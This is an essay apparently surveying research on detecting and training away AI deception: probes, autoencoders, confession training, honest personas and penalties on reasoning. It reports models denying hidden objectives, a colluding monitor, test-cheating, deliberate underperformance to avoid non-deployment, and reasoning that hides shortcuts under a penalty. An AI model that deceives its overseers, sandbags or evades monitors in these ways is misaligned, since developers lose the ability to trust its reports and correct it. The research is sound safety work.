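FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, thinks access to internals is the more promising way to detect deception. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), its deception team argues that a model could learn to deny misconduct by reflex, but that lying only when it won't get caught probably requires a strong internal representation of the truth. A tool could then look for that representation, even if a monitor that sees only outputs would have nothing to find. To illustrate this, the team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having this aim. The model denied the aim convincingly to a monitor that could only ask questions.

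Another risk is that a monitor that is a language model may collude with the model it monitors. The team trained one that judged nearly all transcripts accurately but always approved its own answers about biological weapons. A linear probe has no goals, so it can't collude. The same is true of the Jacobian lens, but less clearly of a natural language autoencoder, because its verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest the reward for reconstruction may lead the verbalizer to report what the target would hide, but the example of the swapped test results shows why the reward can't guarantee this.

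FAR.AI's team acknowledges that nobody knows how well tools that read a model's internals will work in situations unlike those they were trained on. The results so far are mixed. For example, Fayyazi and colleagues' probes forecast violations only about as well as monitors that read text.

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, raises a different problem in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*. Suppose a tool indicates that an action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Redwood Research doubts that this finding would persuade a company to stop using the model, even with very good reasons to trust the tool. Evidence for such a costly step would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

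The two arguments are compatible, since FAR.AI's is about finding deception and Redwood Research's is about convincing others of it. Redwood Research also argues that internal evidence could lead investigators to an input that makes the model do something plainly bad, or help them decide whether an act of sabotage was deliberate. Redwood Research adds that developers who trust the tool could take more precautions, and that a company could commit in advance to act on certain findings.

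The Russian case shows how internal evidence can lead to more persuasive evidence, because anyone with access to the training data could read the faulty examples without knowing how an autoencoder works. The blackmail test is less convincing. Anyone can understand the 13 transcripts it produced, but researchers had altered the model first, so a sceptic could blame the alteration.

If a decoder indicates that a coding agent knew the tests had failed when it wrote "passed", an investigator can show the agent's user the log, which proves that the report was false. The decoder's output adds evidence that the agent knew. A model that is waiting for a rare opportunity to misbehave may have left no such record. Internal evidence would be most valuable in that case because nothing else could reveal the danger, but people would also be hardest to persuade without a record to check it against.

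## Can training make a model's reports match its internal states?

Developers could train a model to report truthfully on itself instead of relying on a decoder, which may expose a false report but doesn't change the model's later ones. To do so, they need to know which reports to reward, but they usually can't see the internal state that a report should match. Some researchers therefore reward admissions that are easy to verify, and others train a secret into the model so that they know what an honest report would contain.

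### A reward for confessing

OpenAI published its first results on confession training in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 Thinking answer the user and then, when asked, write a second report listing its instructions and whether it had followed each one. OpenAI rewarded this confession for honesty alone, separately from the answer. A model that cheated in its answer could keep the reward for that answer and get more by admitting it. In stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid it 4.4% of the time.

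A language model judges the confessions, and the model being trained might learn to fool this judge. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward than trying. In its confession, a denial might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can instead show exactly how it cheated. If the judge accepts a true confession with probability *h* and a false denial with probability *d*, honesty earns more reward whenever *h* > *d*.

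In one experiment, the model had to write letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge scoring them was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long. As training went on, the judge missed more and more of the faulty letters. But the model's confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate until they were right nearly every time. Once the model confesses to a miscount, the judge has only one claim to check.

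For subtle misconduct, the average reward for confessing (*h*) may be smaller than the average reward for denying (*d*). If a denial gets past the judge 99% of the time and the judge misunderstands 5% of true confessions, denying earns 0.99 on average and confessing earns 0.95. The model then does best by predicting what the judge would find and admitting only that. When developers can recognise the misconduct, they can lower *d* by giving the judge more time to think or by planting known chances to cheat.

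OpenAI compared the model's confessions with its behaviour, such as the actual number of words in a sentence, but had no independent knowledge of its internal states. A model that sincerely miscounts can give a wrong confession that still matches its internal states. Barak and colleagues report that confessions failed more often when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose.

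The researchers also compared the model's confessions before and after training, in situations unlike the training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to report breaking an instruction and less likely to report being unsure. This could reflect greater thoroughness as much as greater honesty, since the model seldom lied in its confessions even before training.

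In one of these tests, confessions seemed to get worse. The model had read that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it gave wrong answers on purpose. After training, it often admitted the answers were wrong but didn't explain that it had been trying to stay below the limit. Anyone with an answer key can find the wrong answers, but the reason for them is much harder to establish without the model's help.

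### Admitting to a secret instruction

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit much simpler things. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each. The model answers correctly in one and wrongly in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

After training on these 770 conversations, the model received longer tasks of 20 to 150 turns. Its prompt contained an objective and an order to keep it secret. In one task, the model had to book flights for a group of visitors, and its secret objective was to use only American Airlines, although other flights were far cheaper. When the researchers later asked whether it had a hidden objective, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it, while the trained model nearly always admitted it.

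They measured this with the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of hidden objectives that the model admits) and precision (the share of its admissions that are true).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The trained model reached an average F1 score of 0.98 for admitting hidden objectives, up from 0 for the original model. A model would score 0.98 if, for example, it admitted 97 of 100 hidden objectives and falsely confessed once in 100 tasks without one, which gives a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 97/98.

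Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original model. Starting with a multiple-choice question worked best, and leaving it out led to more denials and refusals. The trained model still completed its hidden objectives about as often as before.

Li and colleagues knew what an honest answer was because they had put the objective in the prompt. The model could read it there too, so the task required no introspection. Training changed how readily the model disclosed this accessible information. The model disclosed the instruction whether or not it had managed to carry it out, which suggests that it was reporting its prompt more than its own behaviour. The experiments didn't include objectives acquired in training, which a model can't read in its prompt.

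### An honest persona inside the model

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) did test a model with a secret acquired in training. The model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that, like the altered Claude 3.5 Haiku, secretly aimed to exploit its scorers' invented biases and denied doing so.

The method adds a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The ordinary model answers with the adapter off. The researchers then switch the adapter on and insert a short instruction to review the answer. An "honest persona" writes a review that ends in PASS or FAIL. The researchers delete the review before the conversation continues, so it can't affect what the ordinary model writes.

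Training the persona required examples of misconduct that a reader of the answer alone might miss, because otherwise the persona could learn to imitate an outside reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each task with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one likely to cause misconduct. For instance, a model giving feedback on a user's essay might also be told not to upset the user. Claude saw both sets of instructions and the answers to each, and wrote the review of the model's conduct as if it were the model explaining itself.

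The table shows how well different reviewers judged the altered Llama's answers, half of which exploited an invented bias.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| the altered model, without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| the honest persona, adapter on for the whole text | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| the honest persona, adapter on for the review only | 78.0% | 91.5% |

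The persona often named the bias, and sometimes the invented study that described it. The ordinary Llama had never encountered these biases and could only notice that something in an answer looked odd. A persona trained on the altered model's answers did equally well overall, even though its training data excluded every topic related to exploiting rewards.

This is good evidence that the persona discloses knowledge the model otherwise denies having, but weaker evidence that it reads the internal states behind a particular answer. In the more accurate version, the adapter is on while the model processes the conversation again, which changes the activations. The version that reads the original activations was less accurate. The model had also learned about the biases in training, so the persona could recall the list and check the answer against it. In a separate test with no answer to review,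 the persona listed many of the biases from memory.

Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much the persona relies on self-knowledge. They trained one persona for Gemma 3 12B on Gemma's own answers and another on answers by Qwen3 14B. Pairing the answers with the wrong instructions lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for Gemma's answers and by 4.5 for Qwen's. Gemma had never produced Qwen's answers, so the second drop can come only from cues in the text. The researchers therefore attribute the remaining 4.7 points to self-knowledge. This estimate is sound only if such cues matter equally in both sets of answers, which may not be true.

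The researchers knew which biases the altered model had learned, but they had no independent evidence of what it represented while writing each answer. The persona also did badly at detecting made-up statistics unless its training covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, and if so, an honest persona would have nothing to disclose.

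### Describing the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, published in August 2026, describes a method that labels every training prompt with how good its evaluator is. After training, developers use a label for a better evaluator than any in the training data.

In one of the two experiments, Qwen2.5 7B had to judge a user's answer to a one-digit sum. The label gave the evaluator's suggestibility *s*, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. If a user claimed that 3 + 4 = 8, the model earned a reward of 1 for disagreeing and *s* for agreeing. When the label was set to zero after training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained on the same rewards without labels. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit. The method worked well in only six of nine training runs.

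The rewards in this experiment were less misleading than they may seem, because disagreeing with a wrong sum earned more than agreeing whenever *s* was below 1. The model saw many such cases and had to extend the pattern to a stricter evaluator. In the hidden diamond problem, developers would need the model to extend a pattern to an evaluator who notices tampering that no person would notice.

In the other experiment, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased writing, the model gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when it was trained without the labels. Before fine-tuning, it scored 82.0%, though it refused to answer more often. The labels offset only part of the damage from the slanted data.

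Neither experiment measured an internal state. The researchers knew the correct sums, but they didn't check whether the model represented a sum as wrong when it agreed with the user.

### Making self and other look alike

Self-other overlap training acts on the activations directly. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio, who proposed it for language models in 2024, reasoned that a model needs to represent others differently from itself in order to deceive them. They ran a model on matched pairs of prompts, one about the model and one about someone else, and trained it to reduce

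average of ‖*h*(self) − *h*(other)‖²

where *h* is the activations at a chosen layer. In their main test, the model had to direct a would-be burglar to one of two rooms, only one of which held something expensive. Mistral 7B pointed to the wrong room in 73.6% of cases before the training and 17.2% afterwards. For Gemma 2 27B, the figure fell from 100% to 9.3%.

The prompt specified which room held the expensive object, so the researchers knew the right answer, but they had no independent measure of what the models believed about the burglar. A trained model might name the right room because it answers as if asked where it would go itself. That would make it truthful here, but could make it worse at honest work such as teaching, which also requires knowing what others wrongly believe. The method also doesn't help with a model that is wrong about itself, because its false reports don't depend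 on treating others differently from itself.

### What a reward for honesty rewards

All of these methods rely on something developers can measure, whether a judge's score, an admission, a PASS or FAIL, or a distance between activations. A model can do better on these measures by being honest, but also in any other way that satisfies them. Training has no separate check for honesty, so it strengthens whatever earned the reward, even if that was not honesty.

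Suppose an agent gives 100 false reports and a detector catches 90 of them. Developers then penalise the agent for every alarm until the alarms stop. This could happen because the 90 reports became honest, leaving ten false ones, or because they are still false but no longer set off the detector, leaving all 100. The detector raises no alarms in either case, so developers can no longer use it to tell whether training made the agent more honest.

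*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

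According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% during the same run. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the problem was shrinking fast.

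Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that set the reward. Such wording stayed about as frequent throughout that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop. It is less clear that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, since models often find more of them as training continues. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Google doesn't attribute the drop in wording to a plan by the model. A penalty on certain words favours reasoning without them, whether or not the model represents a wish to hide anything.

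Confession training raises a model's reward when it mentions a shortcut in its confession, whereas the penalty in Google's run lowered the reward when the model mentioned one in its reasoning. Keeping the two rewards separate, as OpenAI does, avoids penalising a model for admitting a shortcut. The problem with the judge remains, because an incomplete confession can still earn its reward if it satisfies the judge.

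Experiments in 2026 found that training a model against a detector of deception in its activations can make the model either honest or able to conceal its deception. A model may also come to represent its own rationalisation as true, in which case its report matches its internal state but both are false.

### Testing only, or training too

Because of these risks, some researchers would keep internal readings out of training and use them only for tests. A probe that has never influenced the reward creates no training pressure to change what it detects, so its readings should stay about as informative as they were. Developers could then use it to check other methods, for example by comparing a model's confessions with the probe's readings. Google similarly doesn't penalise a model's written reasoning, and gives the accidental run as an example of why.

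Even a detector that developers use only for tests affects which models they release. Suppose they try 20 ways of training a model. One produces an honest model, 18 produce models that deceive and set off the detector, and one produces a model that deceives without setting it off. Choosing a model that raises no alarm improves the chance that it is honest from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2. But if the developers kept adjusting the training until every alarm stopped, they would select for models that deceive without being detected. This selection pressure is still far weaker than that of training with a reward, which can adjust the weights thousands of times.

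The case for also using the readings in training is that, if the ordinary reward favours cheating, a detector used only for monitoring will record the cheating while training continues to strengthen it. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, tested a related remedy on written reasoning by having one language model read a coding agent's reasoning and including its verdict in the agent's reward. A small amount of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but too much taught them to hide their intentions while still cheating often. This supports training on a monitor, but only within limits.

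*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports a more favourable result over longer training. It trained detectors to recognise cheating while a model writes code, and penalised the model when they flagged it. A separate model, GPT-5.4, then judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests had cheated, and found that 1.5% had in the best setup. When training continued at a moderate penalty, cheating fell to 0.0%, compared with 50.9% under a penalty based on self-reports. The HACKTRACE models also solved more problems without cheating, in 21.3% of attempts compared with 12.5%.

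The advantage depended on the size of the penalty. At half that strength, *HACKTRACE* did worse than the self-report penalty. At ten times the strength, both nearly eliminated cheating, and the difference between them was too small to be reliable. So a limit on training can't simply mean a weak penalty, because the weak one was less successful in this experiment. The experiment measured cheating in code and didn't test whether the models' reports about their work matched their internal states.

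I find the case for training under limits convincing only where developers keep other evidence out of the reward. For a coding agent, they could penalise the agent when a probe indicates a false report, and separately compare its reports with test logs that it can't edit. If the probe flags fewer reports but false reports don't become rarer, the probe is no longer measuring honesty and developers should stop training against it. A second probe would be a weaker check, since two probes trained on the same labels may miss the same cases. Logs can't settle whether the agent's reports about what it knew or why it acted are true. For those reports, the evidence that developers would need to keep out of the reward is often the reading of the agent's internal states.
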